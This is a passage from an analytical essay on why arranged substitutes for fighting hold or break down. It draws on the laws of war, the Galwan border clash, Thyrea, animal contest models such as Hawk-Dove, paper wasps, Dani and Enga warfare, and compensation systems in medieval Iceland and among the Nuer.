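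Restraint in using gas depended heavily on fear of retaliation, though many officers also doubted that gas would be much use in a war of movement. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used gas in China, both against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Germany murdered people with gas in extermination camps while its armies refrained from using it at the front. A clear limit lets both sides know what would bring retaliation, but it doesn't protect anyone who can't retaliate.

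Even the rule "no gas" leaves some cases unclear. American troops used tear gas in Vietnam, and their government maintained that the ban did not cover it.

### Which laws of war states have kept

James Morrow, a political scientist, has studied compliance with the laws of war across most of a century of wars. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, explains compliance by agreements that states accept publicly and enforce on each other through reciprocity, meaning that each side responds in kind to the other's restraint and violations. There is seldom anyone else to enforce them. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, argues that international law works only as far as the parties can enforce it on themselves.

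According to the legal scholar Chilton's review of Morrow's later book, the data cover all wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion in China in 1899 to the Gulf War in 1991. Morrow divided each war into pairs of enemies, such as the United States and Japan in the Second World War. He then graded how well each member of a pair complied in nine areas, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians.

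Enemies were more likely to show restraint, and reciprocity between them was stronger, when both had ratified the relevant treaty. This is roughly what one would expect if treaties work by making a rule common knowledge, since ratification by only one side gives a state little information about how its enemy will behave. Ratification made democracies more likely to comply but had no effect on the behaviour of non-democracies. A signature is therefore useful to the other side only if it is some indication of what the signer intends to do.

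States choose which treaties to ratify, though, and those that already intend to behave well may be the most willing to ratify them. This could explain part of the link between joint ratification and restraint. The stronger reciprocity is harder to explain this way, because good intentions alone would not make a state match its enemy's conduct more closely.

Compliance also varied by subject, and was worse where individual soldiers had more scope to break the rules on their own. States complied best with the limits on chemical and biological weapons and worst with the rules that protect civilians. This suggests that a clear rule is not enough, because "do not kill prisoners" is about as clear as "no gas", and soldiers have broken it far more often.

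The difference may lie in how much a breach shows about the leadership's intent. An army needs stocks, trained units and orders from above to use gas, so a gas attack shows what the leadership has decided. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner, and the other side can't easily tell whether this was a crime that his officers will punish or a policy that they ordered. Retaliating every time may destroy a limit that both governments wanted to keep, but never retaliating lets a government order such killings and blame its soldiers. The rule against gas is clear and only leaders can break it, so Morrow's ranking can't show how much each of these features contributes.

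According to the publisher's description of *Order within Anarchy* (2014), Morrow also found that violations come early in wars. That is when each side knows least about how the other interprets the rules, which may explain the violations. But states that never intended to comply would presumably also break the rules from the start, and a count of violations can't easily separate the two explanations.

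### The missing clause at Thyrea

If Herodotus's *Histories* is right, Sparta and Argos had agreed on who would fight, where everyone else would go and what the winner would get, but not on how to tell who had won. They may have thought it too obvious to mention, since one group would normally destroy the other or drive it off.

By the following century, Greeks usually gave the victory in a battle to the side that held the field and the bodies. If that custom already existed, the Spartans had a good case, because their survivor, Othryades, had stayed. But the Argives, with two men alive, could answer that it didn't apply to a fight to the last man between equal numbers. If Greek warfare had unwritten rules, they didn't help the two cities agree on a winner, though Brouwers notes that historians who believe in such rules often cite this battle.

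Sending the armies home prevented interference, but it also left nobody to watch. When night fell, no one was there to stop the two Argives, Alcenor and Chromios, from running home, or to make them and Othryades agree on the result first. A few unarmed observers from each city might have been enough.

Argos still wanted the land after losing the battle that followed. Herodotus reports that the Argives passed a law, backed by a curse, forbidding men to grow their hair and women to wear gold until the city recovered Thyrea. Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* describes how they raised the matter again about 130 years later, in 420 BC, during treaty talks with Sparta. They first asked for arbitration by another state or a private person, but the Spartans refused to discuss it. The two sides then drafted a fifty-year truce that allowed either city to formally challenge the other to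 a battle for the land, provided that neither was suffering from plague or at war. The winners could not pursue the losers across the border. The Spartans at first thought this arrangement "mere folly", but they badly wanted the friendship of Argos and accepted it.

The negotiators had clearly thought about timing and about how far the violence could spread. They also remembered what had gone wrong before, since in Thucydides's account the clause refers to the earlier fight as one in which both sides claimed victory. Yet they did not define winning. They may have assumed that a battle between whole armies would leave an obvious loser. That assumption was never tested, because Argos allied itself with Athens instead.

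### Fists and stones on the Chinese-Indian border

In November 1996, China and India signed an agreement on military restraint along the Line of Actual Control, which separates the territory each holds in the Himalayas. According to the text quoted by the Indian news site Firstpost, neither side may open fire, use hazardous chemicals, set off explosions or hunt with guns within two kilometres of the line.

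In June 2020 soldiers from the two armies fought in the Galwan valley with their bare hands, sticks and rocks. Liu, writing in the *South China Morning Post*, reported 20 Indian soldiers dead and 76 injured, and credited the 1996 agreement for the absence of gunfire. China later acknowledged four deaths on its side. When critics in India asked why the government had sent men into danger unarmed, the foreign minister replied that they had been carrying firearms but had not used them because of a long-standing practice under the agreements of 1996 and 2005.

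If that is right, armed soldiers watched their comrades die and did not shoot. The agreement may not be the only reason, since both countries have nuclear weapons and soldiers who fired into a hand-to-hand fight in the dark could easily have hit their own side. Still, the clear rule against shooting held while a vaguer one in the same agreement failed. Both governments had promised not to use their military capability against each other, and Firstpost concluded that China had either interpreted this differently or disregarded it. Chinese officials blamed Indian troops for crossing the line. Each government could defend its own reading of that promise but could not have explained away rifle fire.

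The two governments have never agreed where the line runs. Their 2005 protocol, which Outlook India reproduces, still refers to the "clarification and confirmation" of its alignment. Where their versions differ, an Indian and a Chinese patrol can each be on its own side of the line as it sees it, and each will take the other for the intruder. This disagreement affects the ban on firearms less than it would a rule about who may patrol where. If the two versions are only a few hundred metres apart, patrols that meet between them are within two kilometres of the line on either version, so the ban applies to both.

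The ban has not held perfectly since Galwan. Indian newspapers reported soon afterwards that the army had allowed commanders to use firearms in extraordinary circumstances. In September 2020 soldiers fired shots near Pangong Lake, reportedly the first on the border in 45 years, and each side blamed the other. Troops again fought without guns when they clashed near Tawang in December 2022, although by Schelling's reasoning a limit that someone has openly crossed should be hard to restore, because neither side can be sure that the other still respects it. The shots at Pangong had injured nobody, which perhaps made it easier for both governments to treat them as an exception.

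In October 2024 the two governments reached an agreement on patrolling, which Vision IAS (2024), an Indian exam-coaching site, lists alongside the earlier border accords. In August 2025 they agreed to set up an expert group to seek an early start on defining parts of the border. At the start of 2026 they still had no agreed line, so patrols could meet in places that both sides claimed.

### Two owners of one patch of sunlight

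Biologists have created disputes of this sort on purpose. In the summer of 1976 Nick Davies, a zoologist, watched speckled wood butterflies in Wytham Woods, near Oxford. The males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor. When a second male entered an occupied patch, the two spiralled around each other for a few seconds and then the intruder left. Davies caught some owners and kept them in a net until another male had moved in. When he released them, the new occupant always won, even after only a minute or two in the patch.

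This looked like a real case of something Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) had worked out in theory. In their model, animals can settle a contest by a difference unrelated to strength or to the value of the prize. Ownership could be such a difference, and "the owner stays" would then work like a coin toss that both animals can see. Maynard Smith and Parker did not claim to have found a pure example in nature, and thought it unlikely that one existed.

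Davies then tried to slip a second male into an occupied patch without the first one noticing. In a 2016 interview with Sridhar, published in *Revisiting Davies 1978* (2018), he recalled succeeding only about five times. When the two males met, they fought much harder than usual, and Davies's original paper put these flights at roughly ten times the normal length. He compared the males to two drivers arguing over a parking space. He did not record who won, which later embarrassed him.

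Later studies have undermined this explanation. In *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, Wickman and Wiklund (1983) filmed contests between males of the same species. The contests averaged 50 and 85 seconds in the first two days and 10 seconds after a week, and prior ownership did not settle them. Long fights therefore don't require two owners. In *Residency effects in animal contests*, Kemp and Wiklund (2004) concluded that the butterflies do not use residency as an arbitrary way to settle a contest. Takeuchi (2016) reports in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?* that both teams showed that a male who leaves his patch for a while can retake it from a newcomer, the opposite of what Davies had seen.

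Leimar and McNamara (2023, *Game theory in biology*) think owners usually win because they fight better or value the territory more. Davies told Sridhar that he had accepted the idea of an arbitrary rule too quickly. He now suspects that his intruders left because patches became vacant so often that none was worth a long fight, which means a low V in the honouring condition. Takeuchi doubts that the males are competing in the usual sense. They have no weapons and may not be able to tell the sex of another butterfly in flight, so each may be chasing a possible mate until he gives up.

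Great tits fight over a territory that two pairs have both occupied. For *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)* (1982), Krebs removed resident pairs and released them after replacements had moved in. The contests that followed were longer and more often physical than ordinary ones between residents and intruders. But the replacements' chance of winning rose with how long they had held the territory, which a simple rule of ownership would not predict. The birds may come to value a place more as they get to know it, in which case both pairs have good reasons to fight and neither is confused about a rule. Thyrea and the Himalayan border are better evidence than the butterflies that fights can start because two parties interpret a rule differently.

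### What a workable rule specifies

The rules for a substitute contest have to settle who may take part, what is forbidden, what counts as winning, and what happens afterwards. Sparta and Argos covered the first point well. Morrow's findings suggest that states also need rules for people who act without orders. For instance, they could agree that each army will punish its own offenders where the other can see it. Without such rules, neither side can tell whether a violation was an individual's crime or the other side's policy.

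A ban on one visible act is easy to check, but it leaves every other act open. Soldiers at Galwan kept to the rule against firearms and killed one another with clubs and stones. A ban on all hostile acts would cover those weapons, but the parties would argue about every shove. It may be best to combine a precise ban on the most dangerous acts with a looser promise about the rest, as China and India did, and to accept that the looser promise will sometimes fail. The wording should also describe the harm and not the device, or someone will find another device, as the Germans did when they released gas from cylinders instead of projectiles. Duelling codes were much more detailed and even set the distance between the two men. None of this helps if the other side can't check compliance, which may be especially hard with promises built into an AI agent.

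Rules should set out the response to a breach as carefully as they set out what follows a victory. Many states that joined the Geneva Protocol reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first, so both sides knew in advance what retaliation to expect. If the parties have not agreed on a permitted response, the victim's retaliation may look like a new breach, and onlookers may not know whom to blame.

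Winning is hardest to define, because no definition covers every way a fight can end. A fallback rule can settle unclear results, but it can also reward the loser for disputing a clear one. Sparta already occupied Thyrea, so if the rule had left the land with its holder whenever the two sides disagreed about the winner, Sparta could have kept it by disputing a loss. A coin toss has the same fault. With a stake of 100, a loser who can force a toss just by complaining raises their expected winnings from 0 to 50. A fallback is therefore safe only if someone other than the loser decides whether the result was unclear.

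## When breaking the rules pays

Even a clear rule with an impartial judge can fail if a party gains enough by breaking it. In the running example, returning to full conflict was worth 30 to the loser, given an even chance of winning, a stake V of 100, a cost c of 20 and no gain g from surprise. Doubling the stake raises that value to 80, while halving the cost raises it only to 40. At the original stake and cost, if a surprise attack improves the loser's chances from five in ten to eight in ten, g is 30 and fighting is worth 60. The same surprise would add 60 if the stake were 200, because better odds are worth more when the stake is larger.

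Some of the clearest work on these three terms concerns animals, which have no judge to appeal to.

### Hawks and Doves

John Maynard Smith, a British biologist who brought game theory into the study of evolution, reduced the problem to a game between two types of animal. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers a serious injury. A Dove only displays, and leaves if the other attacks. Winning the prize raises an animal's number of offspring by V, and a serious injury lowers it by C. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C. When two Doves meet, neither is hurt, and each has an even chance of outlasting the other and taking the prize.

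| Average payoff to | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Suppose V is 60 and C is 100. In a population of Doves everyone averages 30, but a lone Hawk would get 60 from every contest, so Hawks spread. In a population of Hawks everyone averages −20, and a lone Dove, which gets 0, does better. The mixture stops changing when both types do equally well. If h is the share of Hawks, a Hawk averages h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V and a Dove averages (1 − h)V/2. These are equal when

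**h = V/C**

With these figures the population settles at 60 per cent Hawks, and both types average 12, compared with 30 if all were Doves. Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that contests between evenly placed rivals are likely to produce such a mixture. If V is greater than C, Hawks take over completely, because even fighting another Hawk is then worth more than running away.

Two Hawks meet in h² of all contests, or 36 per cent here. If V rises to 90, 90 per cent of animals are Hawks and 81 per cent of contests become fights. If C rises to 200 with V still at 60, 30 per cent of animals are Hawks and only 9 per cent of contests become fights. The average loss from injuries also falls, from 18 to 9 per animal per contest, although each injury is twice as bad. More dangerous weapons can therefore make a population safer, as long as the animal that starts a fight runs the same risk as its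 opponent.

### Restraint backed by retaliation

Unlike Hawks and Doves, real animals can respond to what an opponent does. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) simulated contests between animals that could do this. They wanted to know why, for example, males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs. Biologists usually explained such restraint by its benefit to the species, and Maynard Smith and Price asked whether it could also benefit the individual.

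In their model, two equally strong animals took turns. At each turn an animal could use a harmless tactic, use a dangerous one or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10 per cent chance of seriously injuring the opponent, who then had to retreat. Winning was worth 60 and serious injury cost 100, with small adjustments for scratches and for time saved. The computer ran 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies:

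- Mouse never used dangerous tactics and fled from anyone who did.
- Hawk always used them.
- Bully attacked, but fled from an opponent that kept fighting back.
- Retaliator used them only in reply.
- Prober-Retaliator behaved like Retaliator but occasionally tried an attack, and kept attacking if the opponent didn't reply.

| Average payoff to | Against Mouse | Against Hawk | Against Retaliator |
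|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| Bully | 80.0 | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 56.7 | −20.1 | 26.9 |

No strategy does better than Retaliator in a population of Retaliators, and a Hawk does very badly there. Retaliators fight as fiercely as Hawks when attacked, but they are almost never attacked.

Mouse does as well as Retaliator as long as nobody attacks, so Mice can become more common by chance. A long peace may therefore weaken the readiness to retaliate that the peace depends on. Each additional Mouse also makes unprovoked attacks more rewarding, and Maynard Smith and Price calculated that once Mice exceed 7 per cent of the population, Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator as the most common type. Retaliator doesn't quite meet the strict definition of stability they give later in the article, because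 it does no better against a Mouse than another Mouse does.

Maynard Smith and Price also describe two changes that would make Hawk the stable strategy. One is to raise the chance that a dangerous move causes serious injury from 10 to 90 per cent. A simplified calculation, which ignores scratches and time, shows why this works. Suppose one animal strikes first and the two then trade blows until one is seriously hurt. If each blow succeeds with probability s, the first striker wins with probability 1/(2 − s), which is 53 per cent when s is 0.1 and 91 per cent when s is 0.9. With payoffs of 60 for winning and −100 for serious injury, striking first is worth about −16 in the first case and 45 in the second, compared with 30 from a harmless contest. Attack becomes the better choice once s passes about 77 per cent, because the victim would still retaliate if it could but is usually too badly hurt.

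This increases g in the honouring condition. The weapon has become more dangerous, as it did when C rose in the Hawk-Dove game, but the danger now falls almost entirely on whoever is slower. Maynard Smith and Price thought few species were like this, because animals with such weapons would too often kill their own relatives.

### When there is nothing to save for later

The other change was to make an uninjured retreat as bad for the animal as a serious injury. This would be true of an animal that fights only once and whose chance of leaving offspring depends entirely on the result. Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar studied this case in *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), with a version of their sequential assessment game in which a fight can end in death as well as retreat. They found that whether animals fight to the death depends largely on how valuable the contested resource is compared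 with the animal's future.

A much cruder model than theirs illustrates the idea. Suppose an animal can either leave or fight to the death over something worth V, and let W be the value of the rest of its life. If it leaves, it keeps W, while if it fights, it has an even chance of getting V + W and otherwise gets nothing. Fighting is therefore better on average when V is greater than W. A healthy young stag may have several more mating seasons, so one group of females is seldom worth that risk.

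Some male fig wasps have no wings, and they mate and die inside the fig where they hatched. A male that gives way to a rival gains little by surviving, because he cannot fly off to mate elsewhere, and these males attack one another with large jaws. Milius writes in *Fighting ‘like an animal’ may not be what you expect* that fights to the death are normal only in certain specialised species.

A short future affects both sides of the honouring condition. F is small because there will be few later contests to protect, and c is small because a loser who dies gives up little. Displays of strength may also lose their effect, because bad news about p gives a loser reason to back down only if he has a better option than fighting. Moore (2008) cites Enquist and Leimar's work for the prediction that animals will fight without assessing the opponent when they risk heavy losses for a resource that is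 very valuable to them.

Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, applied similar reasoning to conventions such as "the owner stays". When reproductive success depends heavily on winning contests, evolution won't favour an animal that respects a rule under which it always loses. Grafen called this the desperado effect. An ownership rule can therefore work among animals that all expect to own something eventually, but fail among animals that would never own anything if they followed it.

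### The wasps with painted faces

Many substitutes for fighting rely on signals that take little effort to produce, so why don't weak animals fake them? Maynard Smith and Price noticed this problem with displays of rage. If most animals that look furious are pretending, then an animal that refuses to back down will do well.

The European paper wasp, *Polistes dominulus*, is a good test. Queens that start nests in spring compete for dominance. In the American populations that Elizabeth Tibbetts has studied, queens whose black facial markings are more broken and wavy tend to be larger and higher in rank, though the markings seem to take almost no resources to grow. In 2004 she and James Dale altered some wasps' faces with model-aeroplane paint. Paint that preserved the natural pattern did not make fights worse, according to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, so the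 paint itself probably did not provoke the rivals. Live Science's *Nature Hates a Fraud* adds that a wasp with a false face that won its fight was much more likely to be harassed afterwards.

It wasn't clear how rivals recognised a fake. Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, suspected that they compared a wasp's face with its behaviour. They collected queens around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and altered face and behaviour separately. They painted some wasps to look as strong as the top quarter of the population, and painted others without changing their pattern. They also gave some wasps in each group a chemical that mimics a natural hormone and makes wasps behave more dominantly. Each treated wasp then spent two hours with an untreated stranger of almost the same weight, while an observer who didn't know the treatments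 counted mounts, bites and grapples. They ran 81 trials, about 20 for each combination of treatments.

| Face | Behaviour | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Little aggression, stable ranks |
| Stronger | Unchanged | More aggression than in any other group, and more reversals of rank |
| Unchanged | More dominant | No extra aggression, but more contests in which neither wasp submitted |
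| Stronger | More dominant | Little aggression, stable ranks |

Wasps that looked strong and also behaved as if they were strong escaped punishment. Tibbetts and Izzo argue that rivals keep fighting a wasp with a strong face and weak behaviour because they have a good chance of winning, not because they are enforcing honesty. The harm to the cheat is a by-product.

The experiment measured two hours of aggression, not whether cheats left fewer offspring, so the long-term harm of a false face is an inference. *Facial Patterns are a Conventional Signal of Agonistic Ability in Polistes exclamans* (Tibbetts and Sheehan, 2011) found that a second American species also uses faces to judge rivals. But *P. dominulus* is a recent arrival in the United States, and studies in its native range, by Rita Cervo and colleagues in Italy and by Jonathan Green and Jeremy Field in Spain, did not find that facial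 markings signal status. The signal may exist only in some populations.

Tibbetts and Izzo report that wasps judge a rival by its face, whether or not the face is accurate, in brief contests over something of little value, but test the rival when the resource is valuable or the relationship will last. If this holds generally, an easily produced display is a good substitute for fighting over small things but loses influence as V rises.

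### The Dani and their swamp

In 1961 an expedition from Harvard's Peabody Museum filmed battles among the Dugum Dani, farmers in the Baliem valley of western New Guinea. One side shouted a challenge, and if the other accepted, several hundred men met at an agreed place. They stopped for rain and rested at midday, when they shouted insults that made both sides laugh. The anthropologist Karl Heider counted nine battles and nine raids in five and a half months, as quoted in culture-of-peace.info's *The History of the Culture of War*. Nobody died in the battles, but the raids, which were small ambushes of people who had strayed too near the frontier, killed six men and boys.

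Then, at dawn on 4 June 1966, hundreds of Dani men attacked settlements in the same area and killed about 125 people in an hour, including women and children. Heider learned the details when he returned in 1968. In *The Dugum Dani* (1970), he admits that his earlier picture of Dani war was "not so much wrong as only half right". He now thought years of "ritual" war alternated with brief outbursts of "secular" war, in which alliances broke apart and people lost their lives, homes and land.

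The northern members of their own alliance attacked the people of Dugum in 1966, whereas in 1961 the Dugum people had fought the Widaia, who lived across the valley floor. As far as anyone knows, neither the Dugum people nor the Widaia ever launched a massacre of this kind against the other, so the 1966 attack does not show that a restrained form of war suddenly collapsed.

In *Dead Birds*, Roscoe (2011) attributes the difference to the terrain. Between Dugum and the Widaia lay swamp half a metre to a metre deep, crossed by two strips of dry land. The narrower strip averaged about 25 metres across where the men fought on it. There was little cover, and by day lookouts in watchtowers would have seen a large force coming. A force that crossed at night could reach the enemy's settlements, but a few defenders could then block the paths home. The two sides had to fight by appointment because neither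 could force the other to fight. They let beaten opponents go because pursuit into the swamp was dangerous, and they could stop for rain because either side could leave. Along the sides of the valley, where the allies lived, the ground was firm and forest hid an approaching army. The attackers in all three known massacres in the area, around 1950, in 1962 and in 1966, took that route.

On this account, the Dani were trying to kill each other all along, and g was close to zero in one direction and large in the other. Roscoe supports this with figures from other highland peoples, most of whom fought on firm ground. About 2 Dugum Dani warriors died for every 100 wounded, compared with 4.9 among the Mae Enga and 7.6 among the Kapauku.

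The argument is persuasive about the battles but less complete about the massacres. Heider names pigs and women as the main causes of quarrels, and neighbors have more occasion to quarrel about both. The allies may therefore have had stronger motives for an attack as well as better terrain for one. Three attacks are too few to separate the effects of motive and terrain.

Roscoe also thinks, following the anthropologist Paul Shankman, that the staged battles warned allies. A confederation that turned out many brave men against the Widaia showed its neighbours that it would be dangerous to attack. If so, the peace with the Widaia that the Dutch administration brokered in September 1961 may have weakened this deterrent by ending a regular demonstration of strength. The end of the battles can't fully explain attacks between allies, though, because the massacre of around 1950 happened while such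 battles were still common.

### Guns among the Enga

The Enga, who live in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, had some effective ways of ending wars. Live Science's *Old Traditions Ease Tribes' Modern Warfare* describes how, from about 1850, their leaders arranged public ceremonies at which people gave their enemies live pigs and other valuables as compensation for deaths. Peace allowed a large trade in pigs to continue. The Enga also refused for a long time to use guns in war, because they wanted to avoid carnage.

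In 1990 some young men broke that rule. *Toward peace* (Wiessner and Pupu, 2012) traces what happened next through records of 501 wars and 129 customary court sessions. Polly Wiessner is an anthropologist who had worked with the Enga since 1985, and Nitze Pupu is an Enga law graduate. The University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012) gives their figures for average deaths per war.

| Period | Deaths per war |
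|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–1995 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–2005 | 10 |
| 2006–2010 | 5 |

Few outsiders reached the Enga before the 1950s, so the earliest figure must come largely from oral history. The later wars killed 4,816 people, about 1 per cent of the population.

Guns did more than make injuries worse, so this need not contradict the Hawk-Dove game, in which worse injuries make fights rarer. Ambushes and raids replaced open battles, so surprise became a bigger advantage. Clans also hired gunmen, known as "Rambos", who had no farms or families in the valleys they were destroying. And men of about 17 to 28 took over the decision to fight from clan elders. One elder who tried to settle a dispute in the old way told Wiessner that the young men had replied, "Get out of here, old man. Your day has come and gone."

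The honouring condition includes only the losses that fall on whoever decides. Suppose, using invented figures, that a clan has an even chance of winning something worth 100, so the expected gain from war is 50. An elder who is responsible for burned houses, lost gardens and years of compensation might put his losses at 60, which makes war worth −10 to him. A young man with a new rifle and little property might put his at 20, which makes war worth 30 to him. The same weapon can increase the community's losses and still let people who expect to gain from fighting make the decision.

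The guns stayed, but the wars became less deadly. The share of wars that ended after one to five deaths rose from 23 per cent in 1991–1995 to 74 per cent in 2006–2010. The number of wars kept rising until about 2009, so the first improvement was that people stopped them sooner. Wiessner gives three reasons: war had exhausted people and driven them off their land, village courts then offered them a settlement in pigs, and the churches supported peace. The courts had existed since the 1970s but had failed to stop the killing in the 1990s, which suggests that they could succeed only once people were exhausted. Exhaustion alone, though, might only have produced a pause.

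Wiessner and Pupu warned in 2012 that another cycle could follow, driven by discontented young men and disputes over natural resources. Enga has since had very deadly wars. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records deaths in organised violence, traces one of them to a killing in November 2021, allegedly over a piece of land in the Tsak Valley. Two tribal alliances, the Yopo and the Palinau, took sides. An ambush at a funeral in May 2023 set off months of revenge, and at least 60 people had died in that war by the end of August. The tribes signed a ceasefire in September. In February 2024 the Ambulin tribe learned that the Palinau might be about to attack, and ambushed them first. Early counts of the dead ranged from 26 to 64. In September 2024, fighting over land near the Porgera gold mine, also in Enga, killed at least 20 people and perhaps as many as 50, by United Nations estimates.

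The February ambush was a pre-emptive strike of the kind that Maynard Smith and Price's model predicts when the first blow usually decides the fight. Even if the Ambulin did not want a war, they had reason to strike if they believed that one was coming and that waiting would be worse. In 2026 it is still unclear whether such massacres mean that local settlement has failed across the province. Wiessner and Pupu's detailed figures stop around 2011, and a few notorious wars are little evidence about the hundreds of smaller disputes that courts may have kept settling.

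### Which changes are most dangerous

Nobody has counted enough failed substitutes to rank the causes properly, but the evidence here points most strongly to changes that let one side strike before the other can reply. The simulated Retaliators, the Dani and the Enga all fit that pattern, although only the Enga case involved a new technology. Cheating in an arranged battle often relies on surprise too. In *The war of concepts*, a classification of fighting in societies without states, Darmangeat (2026) mentions hidden troops, forbidden weapons and fighting on after the agreed end.

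A weapon that is merely more destructive is less of a threat to a substitute for fighting, and may even strengthen it, if the people who decide on war will suffer from the weapon themselves. The Enga wars became so deadly partly because this condition was not met. When a new weapon appears after an arrangement has worked for decades, it is therefore worth asking who will control the weapon, what they stand to lose, and how many people it can kill.

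A higher stake can make a substitute for fighting collapse even when neither side can surprise the other. A male fig wasp with no secret weapon and no advantage over his rival still fights, because he won't get another chance to mate. Neither the threat of retaliation nor the promise of future contests gives him much reason to stop.

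## Enforcement by third parties

A loser who has little to fear from his opponent may still have to take outsiders into account, who can do four things. They can declare what happened, such as who won or who broke a rule. They can propose terms that neither side wants to be the first to suggest. They can punish a party that breaks the agreement. And they can give the loser an excuse to comply, so that a leader who would look weak giving way to an enemy can say he gave way to a judge or a priest.

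In the honouring condition, a declaration raises q, the chance that others recognise a breach. Good terms raise L, what the loser keeps by accepting. An excuse has much the same effect as a larger L, because it removes a loss that the leader would otherwise suffer for accepting. Punishment raises S and is the only one of the four that requires force.

| Precedent | Who declared the result | Who proposed terms | Who punished a breach | The loser's excuse |
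|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion combat at Thyrea | Nobody | The two cities | Nobody | None |
| Compensation in medieval Iceland | Courts or arbitrators | Arbitrators | The winner and his allies | The arbitrators' standing |
| Compensation among the Nuer | Often the killer himself | A mediator | The victim's kin | The mediator's threats |
| English trial by battle | Judges | Usually the parties | The court and its officials | God's judgment, in theory |
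| Policing by macaques | Nobody | Nobody | Powerful males, who stop fights | None |
| Arbitration between states | Arbitrators or judges | The parties, in advance | Usually nobody | The ruling |
| World Trade Organization | Panels and, until 2019, an appeals body | The parties | The winner, with tariffs | The ruling |

### Judgments that the winner had to enforce

Early Germanic laws set the payment for a killing, called wergild or "man-price", in advance so that nobody had to negotiate it afterward. In Kent, King Æthelberht's code, written around the year 600, set it at 100 shillings for an ordinary freeman. The killer owed 20 shillings before the grave was closed and the rest within forty days.

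Iceland also had compensation for killings, but from about 930 to the 1260s it had no king, police or army to collect it. Chieftains appointed the judges, who met each summer at a national assembly, the Althing. Whoever won a case had to carry out the sentence himself. Friedman's *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* calls this a particularly pure form of private enforcement.

The harshest sentence was full outlawry. Anyone could kill an outlaw without owing compensation, and the law forbade people to feed or shelter him. The court used no force, but friends who might have defended him risked prosecution if they did. Friedman adds that an offender who resisted by force made his position worse, because each injury he inflicted led to another lawsuit and gave more people a reason to join his opponents. A victim too weak to pursue a case could transfer it to someone stronger.

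Icelandic law also gave killers a reason to make the facts public. A man who promptly announced a killing could usually settle it with a payment, whereas one who concealed it was guilty of murder and risked outlawry even if he offered to pay. The courts could fail to reach a decision, because six dissenters among the 36 judges on each of the four main courts at the Althing could block a verdict. In about 1005 the Icelanders added a Fifth Court, which decided by simple majority.

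William Ian Miller, a legal historian, argues in *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (1990) that lawsuits in Iceland were often moves within a feud rather than alternatives to it. A judgment gave the winner allies and a legal right to kill, so it could start the next round of violence. Disputants often preferred arbitrators, who could adjust an award to suit both sides, while a court could do little except outlaw or fine. Respected arbitrators also protected kin who accepted compensation from the taunt that they were carrying a dead relative in their purse.

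Even a generous settlement could fail. In *Njal's Saga*, twelve arbitrators award triple compensation for a man whom Njal's sons have killed, and they offer to pay half of it themselves. Njal adds a silk robe to the pile of silver. Flosi, acting for the dead man's kin, takes offence, trades insults with one of Njal's sons and refuses the money. He later burns Njal's family to death in their house. The saga dates from the late thirteenth century and is partly fiction, but its author evidently expected readers to believe that an insult could wreck a settlement everyone had agreed to.

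The Icelandic courts lasted for about three centuries. They depended on many chieftains having similar strength, so that a loser who defied a judgment could expect to be outnumbered. By the early thirteenth century a handful of families controlled most of the chieftaincies, and their leaders could ignore judgments that nobody else was strong enough to enforce. Decades of civil war followed. Sigurðsson's *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland* dates the country's absorption into the Norwegian kingdom to 1262–1264. Some modern anarchists cite Iceland as a society that managed without a state. Gogłoza's *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* criticises this reading. The civil war suggests at least that private enforcement works badly once a few people are much stronger than the rest.

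### A mediator who could not compel anyone

The Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, had no courts when the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among them in the 1930s. In *The Nuer* (1940), he describes how a killer would flee to the home of a leopard-skin chief, where the avengers could not attack him. The chief then found out how many cattle the killer's family had and urged the victim's family to accept cattle as compensation. The usual amount was forty to fifty head, which could take years to hand over.

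The chief had no men who could force either family to agree. The victim's kin were supposed to refuse at first, out of respect for the dead, and to give way only when he threatened to curse them. Evans-Pritchard thought the chief's mediation succeeded only when both families already wanted peace. The curse mainly gave the victim's kin an excuse to take the cattle without seeming to have sold their relative.

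Whether the families wanted peace depended largely on how close they lived. People in the same village settled quickly, since they could hardly herd cattle together during a feud, while killings between distant sections of a tribe often went unsettled. In a 1953 article, the anthropologist Elizabeth Colson examined the reasons among the Plateau Tonga of what is now Zambia. After a man of one clan killed a man of another, women who had married into the victim's clan and men who lived among its members had ties to both sides. They had the most to lose from revenge, so they pressed for compensation. These relatives were not the only force for peace, however, since the Tonga lived under British rule.

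Robert Bates, a political scientist, reinterpreted Evans-Pritchard's account in 1983. He objected to the idea that a society keeps order because it needs order, and asked why any one family would refrain from stealing its neighbour's cattle. Each family would gain by raiding if the other did not, but both would be worse off if both raided. In his account, fear of revenge deters raids, and compensation lets families settle an injury without carrying out the revenge. Having relatives on both sides of a dispute makes revenge less attractive to the people who must decide on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that revenge is worth 20 to each man in the victim's family and exposes him to dangers that he counts as a loss of 10, so he favours it. A man whose sister has married into the killer's family may lose another 30 if the feud spreads to her household, so he prefers to accept cattle as compensation.

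It is hard to know how much of the peace came from such relatives. Neighbours who intermarry also trade, share pasture and expect to deal with one another for years, any of which might lead them to settle. Evans-Pritchard reports that the Nuer thought a feud never really ended, so the payment of cattle may sometimes only have postponed further fighting.

### English courts that staged the fight

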